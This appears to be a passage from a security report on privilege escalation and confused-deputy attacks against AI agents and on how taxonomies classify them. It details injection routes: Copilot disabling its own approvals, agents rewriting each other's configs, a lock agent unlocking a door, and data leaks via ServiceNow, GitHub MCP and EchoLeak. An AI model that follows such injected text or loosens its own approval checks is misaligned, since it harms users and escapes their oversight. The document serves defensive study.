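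The attacker in this case starts with a permission, unlike the stranger in the shop example, who can only send email. If he went from being able to edit one thing to controlling all the agents in a project, that would be privilege escalation in the classic sense, and it would fit T3 better than T9 if the cause was an overly broad permission. It is unclear from the reported result whether the attack involved misleading instructions. Someone with the right to edit an agent may be able to replace its code or settings directly, without misleading a model, but he might also use the permission to insert misleading instructions that the agent then follows.

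## Attacks that change permissions or pass from one agent to another

In variant D of the shop example, an email gets the support agent to widen its own permissions, which is privilege escalation even in the strict sense of gaining permissions. In variant E, the support agent has no refund tool and asks a finance agent to pay the attacker. No permissions change in variant E, but an attacker can use the same route to change them if the more powerful agent is able to do so. Since 2025, security researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on commercial products.

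### A coding agent that switched off its own approvals

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that can work as an agent inside Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). In mid-2025, it needed the user's approval to run most commands but could create and edit files in the project folder without asking. One of those files held the project's settings, and one setting turned off every request for approval. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes how an attacker could exploit this combination:

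1. The attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as a source file or a web page.
2. The agent follows them and changes the setting, which requires no approval.
3. The harness applies the new setting and stops asking the user.
4. The agent runs the attacker's commands on the developer's computer.

Rehberger demonstrated the attack on Windows and macOS. A version with invisible instructions also worked, though less reliably. He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which was already tracking the issue, fixed it in August.

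Injected text alone could not have changed what the harness allowed. The same is true of the Codex sandbox, and Anthropic describes Claude Code's permission rules in the same way. The attack worked because the model could write to the file where the harness read its rules. Once the model had changed that file, the harness correctly enforced a rule the attacker had chosen, and it would have kept doing so until someone restored the setting.

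Like the operating system, the harness controls access, and it had given the agent fewer rights than the developer's account had. The change gave the agent a new permission in the harness but none in the operating system, where the agent ran under the developer's account before and after. An administrator who compared only the operating system's tables would not notice the new permission.

An agent able to edit its own limits could already have removed them. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, it had the authority all along but not the permission. The harness would have held back an unapproved command before the edit but let it through afterwards.

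*AutoRedClaw* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, lists "privilege override" and "self-modification" as separate risks. Privilege override includes disabling a security control to complete a task, and self-modification includes lowering confirmation requirements. Copilot's change to its settings fits both categories.

### Protecting the settings

Several vendors now treat an agent's settings differently from other files. Cursor's *Agent Security* states that the company's coding agent can edit most project files freely by default but needs approval to change configuration files. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, VS Code users can require approval for edits to sensitive files, and they see a warning the first time they turn off approvals everywhere.

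Anthropic's Claude Code protects a list of files and folders that hold its own settings and those of several other developer tools. A user's standing permission to edit files does not cover writes to these protected files and folders. A project's settings files also cannot start a session with all permission checks switched off. In some modes, a second model decides whether to allow a write to a protected file, so the protection depends partly on that model's judgement.

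These measures have gaps. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that requiring approval for sensitive edits may not stop commands or other tools from changing the files, and that automatic approval can bypass the check. After the Copilot fix, Microsoft published a record of another flaw, *CVE-2025-62453*, which let an attacker bypass VS Code's protections for sensitive files.

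### Agents that change each other's settings

Many developers use two coding agents on the same project, for example to have one review the other's work. In September 2025, Rehberger showed that this could bypass the protection of each agent's own settings. According to Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, vendors had begun to stop agents from overwriting their own configuration without permission, but agents could still write to other files, including another agent's configuration.

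In Rehberger's demonstration, an indirect injection makes Copilot change the configuration of Claude Code. The change takes effect when the developer next starts Claude Code, which loads the new configuration and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's settings. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough to need an immediate fix. In a short commentary, *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Willison (2025) agrees that "sensible agents" had by then locked their own settings and that running several agents together brought the problem back.

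This is still a gain of permission, but Copilot reads the attacker's text and Claude Code gains the permissions, which its user never approved. Copilot's own permissions stay the same, so checking whether the misled agent has gained any would miss the escalation.

In *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, Kaplan (2026) found in March 2026 that Claude Code and Codex generally refused to loosen their own settings, or their sandboxes prevented it, but each would loosen the other's settings. He compares the technique to older attacks on start-up scripts, where an intruder with few rights changes a script and waits for a more privileged program to load it. He also points out that two agents working for the same person can have different privileges, for instance because only one has to ask before running commands.

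A sandbox may not help if both agents share the project folder. The sandboxed agent must be able to edit the project, and the project's files may include the other agent's configuration. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises users to review files changed by a sandboxed agent as they would a contribution from a stranger.

### Permissions that the user approves

Frequent approval requests annoy users, so some coding agents let the model propose a standing rule. If the user accepts the rule, the harness stops asking about any action that matches it. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that text planted in a code repository could reliably lead an agent on a routine task to propose a rule that sounded reasonable but was dangerously broad. These rules covered 56.9 per cent of the test cases for their category of action.

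Whether this is strictly a gain of permission depends on whether a deceived user's approval counts as a grant. The user is entitled to make the rule and clicked to accept it, but she did so because of a justification that an attacker influenced, and she may not understand how much the rule allows. In practice, this resembles the Copilot case, because the harness will keep applying the rule after the task that prompted it has ended.

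Limiting a rule's scope and duration reduces this risk. In some VS Code sessions, for example, a user can approve one exact command for the current session only. She can also save an approval for future sessions, including those after a restart.

### Getting another agent to open the door

Variant E does not require access to any settings. Ji and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack with AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which several agents run like apps on an operating system and can broadcast messages to one another. In their demonstration, a user who has a smart lock agent with a tool for unlocking doors installs a web browser application from a third-party repository. The application comes with a search agent and a search tool.

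The search agent has no access to the lock, but its developer has instructed it, in a system prompt the user cannot see, to ask the smart lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. When the user next searches for something, the search agent broadcasts this request to every agent in the system, and the smart lock agent unlocks the door.

In this version, the untrusted party is the developer of the search agent, so the attack resembles malicious software as much as misleading text. But Ji and colleagues also carried it out with a non-malicious search agent, which passed on an instruction they had put into content it retrieved. An attacker could therefore reach the lock without getting the user to install anything.

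They repeated the attacks on the standard version of AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents send messages to each other directly instead of broadcasting them. They conclude that the weakness is "pervasive" in leading multi-agent systems. The attack succeeded in three set-ups, two of them built on AIOS. This shows that it does not depend on broadcasting, but three set-ups are a small sample for such a broad claim. The case studies show that the attack can work but do not measure how often it does.

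The smart lock agent mistakenly treats a request from another agent as if the user had approved it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as the general pattern of a confused deputy among agents, and notes that it can circumvent many non-AI processes. The shop's finance agent would make the same mistake in variant E if it took the support agent's request as evidence that the shop had approved the refund.

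Vendors can check messages between agents as well as tool calls. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each message before another agent receives it. An attacker's request would then have to pass the classifier, but a request to pay a plausible refund may not look suspicious.

### Two attacks on ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal records. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security products for such software, found two ways to abuse ServiceNow's AI agents. Both could give an attacker administrator rights, but only one depended on misleading a model.

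#### Text in a ticket

In the attack that AppOmni published in November 2025, the attacker has an account that can create tickets but cannot read other people's. He writes instructions into the description of his own ticket. An administrator later asks an agent to categorise that ticket. The agent cannot carry out the instructions, so the system finds another agent that can read and change records. The second agent copies the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where he can read them.

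According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's agents run by default with the rights of the user who started the task. Here that user was the administrator, so the system allowed both the reading and the copying. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. With more complex instructions, Costello also got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. The attacker then gains permissions permanently, because he can log in and use the role himself.

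The agents could find each other because ServiceNow put them in the same team and made them discoverable by default. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this was the expected result of certain default settings and "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. AppOmni recommends separating agents into teams by task and requiring a person to supervise powerful tools. The attack works only if the tools run without supervision.

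#### A forged identity

The other attack, which AppOmni calls BodySnatcher, begins with a failure of authentication. ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret for connecting outside AI agents. Anyone who knew the secret could impersonate a user by supplying that user's email address, without a password or a second check. AppOmni considers these flaws relatively low-risk on their own, because an impostor could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff.

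The agents made the flaws much more serious. Every installation included an agent that could create records of any kind. While posing as an administrator, Costello told the agent to create a new account and give it the administrator role. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, and Costello confirmed. Requiring human approval gave no protection because the system could not detect the impersonation.

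AppOmni reported the problem on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow had replaced the shared credentials and removed the agent. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

| | Text in a ticket | Forged identity |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker starts with | An account that can create tickets | The shared secret and an administrator's email address |
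| Who starts the agent | The real administrator | The attacker, posing as the administrator |
| What is false | The instructions appear to be part of the task | The identity of the person giving the instructions |
| Would a model that ignores injected text stop it? | Yes | No |
| Would sound authentication stop it? | No | Yes |

In the BodySnatcher attack, the instructions to the agent were plain and accurate, and the agent would have been right to follow them if a real administrator had sent them. The incident is therefore evidence of how much damage an impostor can do through a powerful agent, but not of how easily text can mislead one.

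The official labels do not reflect this difference. ServiceNow's record for BodySnatcher is titled "Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation". GCVE's public vulnerability database lists the Copilot flaw, where injected text did lead to a change of permissions, under command injection (*CVE-2025-53773*).

### Whose permission does the request exceed?

In variant E, the support agent lacks the refund tool, the finance agent has it, and both work for the shop. The support agent's request exceeds the attacker's permission, but it may not exceed anyone else's, because the shop is entitled to pay refunds. Whether it does depends on whether the agents are separate principals.

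Suppose both agents share one account that belongs to the shop. The payment system recognises a single principal, which has permission to issue refunds. The support agent therefore has permission to issue refunds but no tool for it, so its request to the finance agent crosses no boundary in the permission table. ServiceNow's agents were in this position when they ran with the administrator's rights. Under the definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, the ticket attack does not involve a confused deputy, because the user who started the task was allowed to read the restricted ticket, even though the person who wrote the text was not.

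If each agent has its own account, the support agent lacks permission to issue refunds, but it gets around that limit by using the finance agent's authority. It would also use that authority when passing on a refund the shop had approved, so the shop has to specify which requests the support agent may make, in addition to giving each agent its own account.

The support agent might not need an existing finance agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a variant in which an agent configures and launches another agent to do what the first is not permitted to do. If the shop's system allows this, separate accounts offer little protection, because the support agent can create another agent with the missing permission.

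#### Permissions delegated for one task

A user can also give an agent fewer rights than she has. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The coordinating agent passes the request to a finance agent, but not the restriction that the task is read-only. The finance agent then makes the payment using a valid credential. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that an email caused the coordinating agent to exceed its instructions.

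The payment exceeds what the user delegated for this task, although she may well be entitled to pay invoices herself. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists confused deputies and escalation through prompt injection as separate threats, but the invoice example fits both. The finance agent uses legitimate authority for the attacker, and injected text leads to an action beyond the task.

The three arrangements give different answers for variant E:

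| How the shop sets up its agents | Does the support agent lack permission? | What the refund exceeds, besides the attacker's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents use the shop's account | No, it only lacks the tool | No principal's permissions, only the shop's instructions |
| Each agent has its own account | Yes | The support agent's permissions |
| Each agent receives limited rights for each task | Yes | The rights delegated for the task |

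When the agents are separate principals, software can enforce a boundary between them, provided the finance agent's harness receives the original task's limits along with the request.

*DelegateGuard* proposes a strict rule for this, under which an agent that delegates work can pass on all or part of its authority but cannot add any. A support agent without authority to issue refunds could then never obtain one by asking the finance agent. This would stop variant E but also prevent the support agent from arranging legitimate refunds. To avoid that, the accounts department could authorise the finance agent directly for each approved refund, and the support agent would only tell the finance agent that a customer was waiting.

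*Delegation Without Trust* would also require every agent's authority to be traceable to a grant from a person. In the shop, the finance agent's authority for a legitimate refund would trace back to the employee who approved it. In variant E, it would trace back only to the shop's general instruction to answer customers' mail, which does not authorise the payment.

Ending a delegation can be difficult too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them. If the shop discovered variant E and switched off only the support agent, the finance agent could still complete any refunds it had already accepted.

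## How security taxonomies classify these attacks

A company that discovers variant A may want to record it under a standard category, so that it can count such attacks and compare its figures with other companies'. OWASP, MITRE, Microsoft and NIST, the American standards agency, all publish lists of categories. They sort attacks by different features, so the same refund can be classed as tool misuse on one list, excessive agency on another and an access control violation on a third.

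### Route, flaw and effect

An attack has a route, a flaw and an effect. The route is the attacker's way in, which in variant A is an email the agent reads. The flaw is the weakness that lets the attack succeed, here a harness that pays any refund the agent requests. The effect is the harm, here a payment of 400 euros to a stranger.

A list that sorts attacks by only one of these features has few overlapping categories but hides some differences. Variants A to E are all one kind of attack when sorted by route, because each begins with a misleading email. Sorting by effect groups A with E, although the shop would have to fix them in different places.

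Most lists of security risks for AI systems mix attack routes, flaws and effects. "Prompt injection" is a route, "excessive agency" is a flaw (the system can do more than it should), and "sensitive information disclosure" is an effect. One event can involve all three, so anyone who has to classify it under a single heading must first decide which feature matters most.

### OWASP's four lists

OWASP has four lists that cover attacks on agents:

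| List | Version | Entries | What the entries describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic threats | 1.1, December 2025 | 17 | Mostly the part of the system under attack |
| Agentic Top 10 | 2026 edition, December 2025 | 10 | Routes, flaws and effects |
| LLM Top 10 | 2026 edition, August 2026 | 10 | Routes, flaws and effects |
| AIVSS core risks | 0.8, March 2026 | 10 | Routes, flaws and effects |

#### The agentic threats

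OWASP groups its 17 threats under six questions about a system: whether the agent works out its own steps, whether it relies on stored memory, whether it acts through tools, whether the system relies on authentication, whether it needs people, and whether it consists of several agents. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats. Tool misuse (T2) and privilege compromise (T3) come under the question about tools, and identity spoofing (T9) is the only threat under authentication.

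This works well as a checklist for someone designing a system, who knows which parts it will have. It is less helpful for classifying a past attack, because one attack can involve several parts. For example, the question about tools and the question about several agents each lead to threats that match variant E.

Version 1.1 also contradicts itself in places. Its introduction says OWASP left out a supply chain threat for agents because the LLM Top 10 already covers the subject, but the list includes one (T17). The summary of T7, "misaligned and deceptive behaviors", limits it to agents that act without direct malicious input, but the detailed description begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. A company that uses T7 for harm without an attacker therefore follows only one of the two descriptions.

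OWASP describes the confused deputy only in the introduction and gives it no number. Its example is an attacker who gets an agent to run database queries that he could not run himself. Anyone recording such a case has to choose among entries such as T2, T3 and T9, none of which is specifically about the confused deputy.

#### The Agentic Top 10

The Agentic Top 10 consists of:

1. Agent goal hijack (ASI01)
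2. Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02)
3. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03)
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04)
5. Unexpected code execution (ASI05)
6. Memory and context poisoning (ASI06)
7. Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07)
8. Cascading failures (ASI08)
9. Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09)
10. Rogue agents (ASI10)

OWASP's entries mix routes, flaws and effects. For example, poisoned memory is a route, insecure communication is a flaw, and a cascading failure is an effect. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that OWASP designed the entries in response to incidents. This helps to explain the mixture, since people tend to remember an incident for its most striking feature, which may be how the attacker got in or the damage that followed.

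#### The LLM Top 10

OWASP (2026) published the current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on 3 August. This list is for applications built on language models in general, whether or not they are agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
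6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Excessive agency has risen from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's agentic threats use the older numbering, with LLM06:2025 for excessive agency and LLM03:2025 for supply chain risks, so a reference to either number is ambiguous without the year.

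OWASP still ranks prompt injection first, although it found few recorded incidents of it. For information disclosure, practitioners' concern closely matches the recorded incidents. One possible reason for the difference is that a company may record a leak of customer data simply as a data leak, without establishing that an injected email caused it. Incident counts would then be too low for attack methods such as prompt injection, but not for outcomes such as information disclosure.

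#### AIVSS

AIVSS is a system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities in AI agents. OWASP's *AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks* (2026) combines the scoring method with its own list of ten risks, which experts ranked from most to least severe. OWASP announced version 0.8 in March 2026, and it was still the latest version mid-year, according to the security company Spektion.

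The list of ten main risks begins with "agentic AI tool misuse", followed by "agent access control violation", and ends with goal and instruction manipulation. In the Agentic Top 10, the corresponding entry, goal hijacking, is first.

The AIVSS entry for access control violations is broad enough to cover all three senses of privilege escalation that researchers use for agents. Its definition requires an attacker to manipulate or exploit an agent's permission system so that the agent exceeds its intended authorization. But OWASP counts exploiting the agent's memory or conversation history as a way to do this, and its examples include misleading text that leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

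### Lists from MITRE, NIST and Microsoft

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts by flaw, and two of its entries apply to the shop's agent. CWE-441, "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')", covers a product that passes on a request without preserving the identity of whoever made it, so the request seems to come from the product itself. CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions.

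Variant A has both flaws. CWE-1427 applies when the email enters the agent's context, and CWE-441 applies when the refund request leaves the harness under the agent's name. CWE-441 fits whether the email contains an order to the agent or only a false notice. CWE-1427 fits an order best, because with a false notice the model may correctly classify the text as part of an email and still treat it as true.

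MITRE's ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage, so a single attack can have several entries, such as one for getting in and another for taking data out. The "privilege escalation" heading is hard to apply to variant A. Its general description requires someone to obtain higher permissions, which doesn't happen in this variant. But the attacker does get a tool invoked, and MITRE's entry on jailbreaks treats that as enough for privilege escalation.

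NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025) groups attacks on generative AI mainly by the attacker's objective: disrupting the system's availability, undermining the integrity of its outputs, compromising privacy, or misusing the system for purposes its owner forbids. An indirect injection can serve more than one of these objectives, so the same misleading email can fall into different categories depending on what the attacker wants.

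Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from those already seen in existing AI systems. All five variants are security failures. The distinction between new and existing failures is harder to apply, because indirect injection affected chatbots before they had many tools, but variant E requires a second agent.

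### The five variants in each scheme

All five variants begin with a misleading email and redirect the agent, so entries for prompt injection and goal hijacking would fit each of them. The table below omits these entries, except for CWE-1427, and lists the more specific ones. "Or" means that two entries fit equally well.

| Scheme | A: refund to the attacker | B: customer records | C: access token | D: wider permissions | E: refund by the finance agent |
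|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP agentic threats | T2, tool misuse | T2, tool misuse | T2 for sending the token, T9 for using it | T3, privilege compromise | T12, communication poisoning, or T14, human attacks on multi-agent systems |
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | ASI02 | ASI02 | ASI03 | ASI03 | ASI02 or ASI03 |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | Excessive agency | Excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Excessive agency |
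| AIVSS | Tool misuse or access control violation | Tool misuse or access control violation | Access control violation | Access control violation | Access control violation or multi-agent exploitation |
| MITRE ATLAS (tactic) | Impact | Exfiltration | Credential access | Privilege escalation | Impact |
| MITRE CWE | CWE-441 or CWE-1427 | CWE-441 or CWE-1427 | CWE-441 or CWE-1427 | CWE-441 or CWE-1427 | CWE-441 or CWE-1427 |
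| NIST AI 100-2 | Integrity | Privacy | Privacy | Integrity | Integrity |
| Microsoft (main division) | Security | Security | Security | Security | Security |

Variant D is the easiest to classify because five of the eight schemes have exactly one entry that fits it, covering either permission changes or excessive powers. Classifying the other variants depends more on the judgement of whoever fills in the form.

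Variant A is hard to classify in AIVSS because it matches two categories. Under tool misuse, OWASP describes an attacker who compels an agent to use legitimate tools harmfully. Under access control violation, it describes "action criteria manipulation", in which an agent may perform an action only under certain conditions and the attacker makes it appear that those conditions hold. The email in variant A fits both descriptions because it claims that the accounts department has approved a refund.

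Variant E has a similar problem. AIVSS lists a "confused deputy pattern" among its access control violations, in which an agent without permission to read some data asks a more privileged agent to fetch it. OWASP gives an example under multi-agent exploitation in which a compromised customer service agent sends fraudulent requests to finance agents, which carry them out. The shop's case is nearly the same, except that OWASP's customer service agent has administrator rights.

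Variant E fits both T12 and T14 in OWASP's list of 17 threats. It fits T12 because the support agent passes false information to the finance agent, and T14 because the attacker exploits the finance agent's trust in the support agent. If two companies each had ten such attacks, one might report ten cases of T12 and the other ten cases of T14.

### Overlaps inside the list of 17 threats

OWASP's own scenarios show the same difficulty. Several of them fit a threat other than the one OWASP chose:

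| Scenario | OWASP's choice | Another threat that fits |
|---|---|---|
| An indirect injection makes an agent send malicious emails on a user's behalf | T9, identity spoofing | T2, because the agent has permission to send email |
| An injection makes an agent run a malicious command through a shell tool | T2, tool misuse | T11, unexpected code execution |
| An attacker gets an agent to invoke temporary administrator rights, then uses a misconfiguration to keep them | T3, privilege compromise | T2, if the agent had permission to invoke those rights |
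| An attacker tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and chain tools to send data out | T6, goal manipulation | T2, which also covers chains of tools |
| An indirect injection replaces a supplier's bank details, and the user pays the attacker | T15, human manipulation | T6, because the attacker has redirected the agent |

For both the email and the shell command in this table, the attacker injects text, the model requests a tool that the agent has permission to use, and the harness runs it. OWASP presumably classified the email as identity spoofing (T9) because its recipients see the user's name. But if an agent works through a user's session, the operating system also records a shell command under that user's name. The name on the action therefore cannot separate T9 from tool misuse (T2) unless it matters only when another person sees it.

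The label for the administrator-rights case depends on which half of the attack one looks at. T3 is a good label for the second half, the misconfiguration, which a company could fix without changing the model. If the rights had expired on time, the attacker might still have used them for a few minutes, and the case would look much more like T2.

Suppose an injected text gets a business assistant to show the wrong account number on a supplier's invoice. If the user then makes the payment, OWASP classifies the attack as human manipulation. If the company has given the assistant a payment tool and it pays the invoice itself, OWASP classifies the attack as tool misuse, although the attacker has written the same text and receives the same money. The distinction has some use because the company has to repair a different step in each case. But if a company automated its payments, it would record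 fewer "human manipulation" attacks and more "tool misuse" attacks without any change in what attackers do.

OWASP acknowledges at least one of these overlaps. It treats "agent hijacking", in which an agent takes in manipulated data and then acts on it, as part of tool misuse and also as a common way to carry out goal manipulation.

### Why OWASP allows overlaps

OWASP writes in AIVSS that some repetition among the entries is intentional because many real cases have the same underlying causes. Tool misuse, goal manipulation and access control violations often overlap or reinforce one another, and OWASP notes in the entries where they do.

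Listing an attack under more than one entry is sensible in a guide to prevention. A developer who reads only the pages on tool misuse should find the attack there, even if someone else would call it an access control violation. The policy causes problems only when people use the same entries to count attacks, because each case then needs a single entry or a rule for dividing it among several.

The lists also overlap because some entries on the agentic lists are special cases of entries on the LLM Top 10. OWASP describes threats to agents as either new or variations of existing ones, and it relates tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3) and rogue agents to excessive agency. PointGuard AI likewise calls ASI03 the agentic evolution of excessive agency and adds that it often follows from prompt injection. Someone can therefore relabel a T2 or T3 case as excessive agency, but cannot tell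 from that label alone whether the case was T2, T3 or something else.

OWASP publishes mappings between its lists. An appendix of AIVSS matches its risks to the Agentic Top 10, and OWASP (2026) has expanded the LLM Top 10's mappings to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and the agentic list. These mappings link entries across lists but do not determine which entry an incident belongs to, so a company that starts with the wrong entry will carry the mistake into every other list.

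### The drafting of ASI02 and ASI03

Volunteer contributors to the Agentic Top 10 discussed these boundaries publicly on GitHub. In *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, Gaurav M and Goodman proposed a first draft of the tool misuse entry. The draft placed an agent's unsafe use of a legitimate tool in ASI02, and cases where the tool itself is poisoned, impersonated or malicious in ASI04, which covers supply chain attacks. One reviewer praised this distinction, but the draft also listed "tool squatting", where an attacker registers a malicious tool that an agent mistakes for a real one, as an example of tool misuse.

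The boundary with ASI03 was harder to draw. The draft included a "cross-agent confused deputy", in which one agent convinces another to perform privileged tasks. A reviewer thought this was an identity problem and belonged in ASI03. Another commenter replied that the example was about choosing the wrong permissions in the first place, not escalating them.

A contributor then proposed a test for attacks in which agent A gets agent B to act:

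- If A acted as a different principal, for example with a false token or a forged signature, the case is an identity problem.
- If A only persuaded B to do something B already had permission to do, the case is tool misuse.
- If A did both, the case is an identity breach leading to tool misuse, and identity is the primary cause if the false identity made the misuse possible.

This is a good test because an investigator can often apply it from the logs. It classifies variant E as tool misuse because the support agent writes to the finance agent under its own name, uses no false credential, and persuades the finance agent to issue a refund that is within the finance agent's permissions.

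The published list seems to take the opposite approach. Giskard (2025), a company that sells tests for AI systems, explains ASI03 with the example of a low-privilege agent that relays a valid-looking transfer instruction to a finance bot, which carries it out without checking what the user originally wanted. PointGuard AI also places this form of the confused deputy under ASI03. Neither example requires a false identity. The table above therefore lists both ASI02 and ASI03 for variant E.

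The reviewers of ASI02 raised the same issue about chains of tools. The draft's example was an agent that reads a database, exports the result to a file and emails the file outside the company, which is variant B with one more step. A reviewer said this example belonged under ASI03 too, and someone replied agreeing to remove it from the draft. Galileo's account of the finished entry still mentions chaining as a way misuse can happen, so the idea was either restored in some form or never fully removed.

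They also disagreed about an email summariser with permission to delete and send messages. One reviewer asked whether this was a classic permissions problem rather than one specific to agents. The respondent agreed that it was "ABSOLUTELY a permissions problem" but kept it because excessive permissions are among the biggest causes of tool misuse. A reviewer also wanted to move the advice on least privilege to ASI03, and the respondent suggested keeping it in ASI02 with a cross-reference.

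The file for the ASI03 draft was previously named "Privilege Compromise", which is OWASP's name for T3. Ken Huang began the draft, and Kellen Carl revised it under the title "Identity & Privilege Abuse". It defines the risk as exploiting trust and delegation between agents to escalate privileges and bypass security controls. This definition is narrower than the title because it leaves out attacks on an agent that works alone, such as stealing its token. However, the draft's examples include this kind of attack, in which agents reveal their credentials after a prompt injection.

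Carl's definition also lists ways to carry out the attack: manipulating permissions directly, exploiting inherited roles, hijacking control systems and exploiting the agent's memory or conversation history. AIVSS's definition of an access control violation has nearly the same list in nearly the same words. Huang also announced the release of AIVSS, so the two definitions likely share an origin. If so, their agreement is not independent evidence that security experts see the category in the same way.

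Carl cut material that other entries already covered. Keren Katz, one of the leaders of the Top 10, asked him to restore the attack scenarios and make each part more concise, and he put them back. The remaining overlap is partly an editorial choice to keep each entry complete. Carl linked the draft to OWASP's LLM Top 10 in the introduction but had not found a good way to link it to OWASP's AIVSS and 17 threats, which he thought might fit better in an appendix.

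### Four incidents under different headings

OWASP has used several real incidents as examples in more than one document:

| Incident | One heading | Another heading |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Supply chain compromise (T17) | Tool misuse (ASI02) |
| Replit | Supply chain compromise (T17) | Rogue agents (ASI10) |
| GitHub MCP | Supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) | Access control violation (AIVSS) |
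| EchoLeak | Goal hijack (ASI01) | Access control violation (AIVSS) |

OWASP released both documents together and describes them as synchronised, but their headings for the Amazon Q and Replit examples differ. "Rogue agents" is the better heading for Replit's deleted database because it does not suggest a compromised component.

#### Amazon Q

Amazon Q is a coding assistant with an extension for VS Code. An attacker edited the extension's GitHub repository to add a prompt that told the agent to wipe the user's system to a "near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published the prompt in version 1.84.0. According to OWASP, the update affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it, but the prompt did not work as the attacker intended.

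"Supply chain" describes the attacker's route, since his text came with the product and he did not need to place it where the agent would read it during a task. "Tool misuse" describes the effect he wanted, which was for the agent to use its ordinary tools against the user's files. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the case as one where agents "bent legitimate tools into destructive outputs", but the prompt failed, so "tool misuse" fits the plan better than the outcome. Someone classifying the attack by its actual effect would have little to record, although the repository was certainly compromised.

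#### The GitHub MCP exploit

The GitHub MCP server is a tool that lets an agent read and change code repositories on GitHub. The attack that OWASP cites has four steps:

1. The attacker writes an issue, a kind of public note about a problem, in a public repository and hides instructions in it.
2. The developer asks a coding agent to check the repository's issues.
3. The agent follows the instructions and fetches data from the developer's private repositories.
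4. The agent puts this data into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository, where the attacker can read it.

This case closely resembles variant B because the agent has permission for each step. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify it as a supply chain vulnerability, using it to show how easily attackers can poison components that an agent loads while running. But the attacker poisoned an issue, which is data, and did not alter the server or its description. Under Gaurav M and Goodman's criterion, the tool was legitimate, so the case would be tool misuse.

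The supply chain heading makes more sense if everything an agent obtains from outside, including text, counts as a supply. But then almost every indirect injection would be a supply chain attack, including the email in variant A.

OWASP uses the exploit twice in AIVSS, both times under access control violation. It names prompt injection as the means in both versions, but emphasises the movement of data from one repository to another in the first and attributes the attack to poor separation between public and private data in the second. Access control violation is probably the most useful of OWASP's headings for a developer, because it points to access that the agent did not need for the task.

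#### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, chats and documents. The attacker sends an email with concealed instructions. When Copilot processes the email, the instructions lead it to collect confidential material the attacker cannot reach and send it out of the company. Aim Labs, the research group that published the attack, described it as the first zero-click vulnerability of its kind in an AI product.

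Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the Copilot attack as goal hijacking, in which hidden prompts make an assistant silently take data. OWASP's AIVSS treats it as an access control violation and calls Copilot a confused deputy that misuses its legitimate privileges. It also uses the term "LLM scope violation" to describe how text from an untrusted outsider reached trusted internal data.

The two headings apply to different steps of the attack. The goal changes when Copilot adopts the attacker's instructions, and the access control problem arises when it retrieves the confidential data. Neither would have happened if Copilot had ignored the email. If it had followed the instructions without access to confidential data, the attacker would have hijacked its goal but obtained nothing.

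Microsoft recorded EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public register of known vulnerabilities, and gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The entry describes the flaw as "AI command injection" that allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information. This description covers the method and effect of the attack but doesn't mention a confused deputy or privilege escalation.

ServiceNow's BodySnatcher flaw has the same score as EchoLeak, although BodySnatcher depended on a forged identity and EchoLeak depended on misleading text. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how difficult an attack is, what access it requires and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Attacks that work in different ways can therefore receive the same score.

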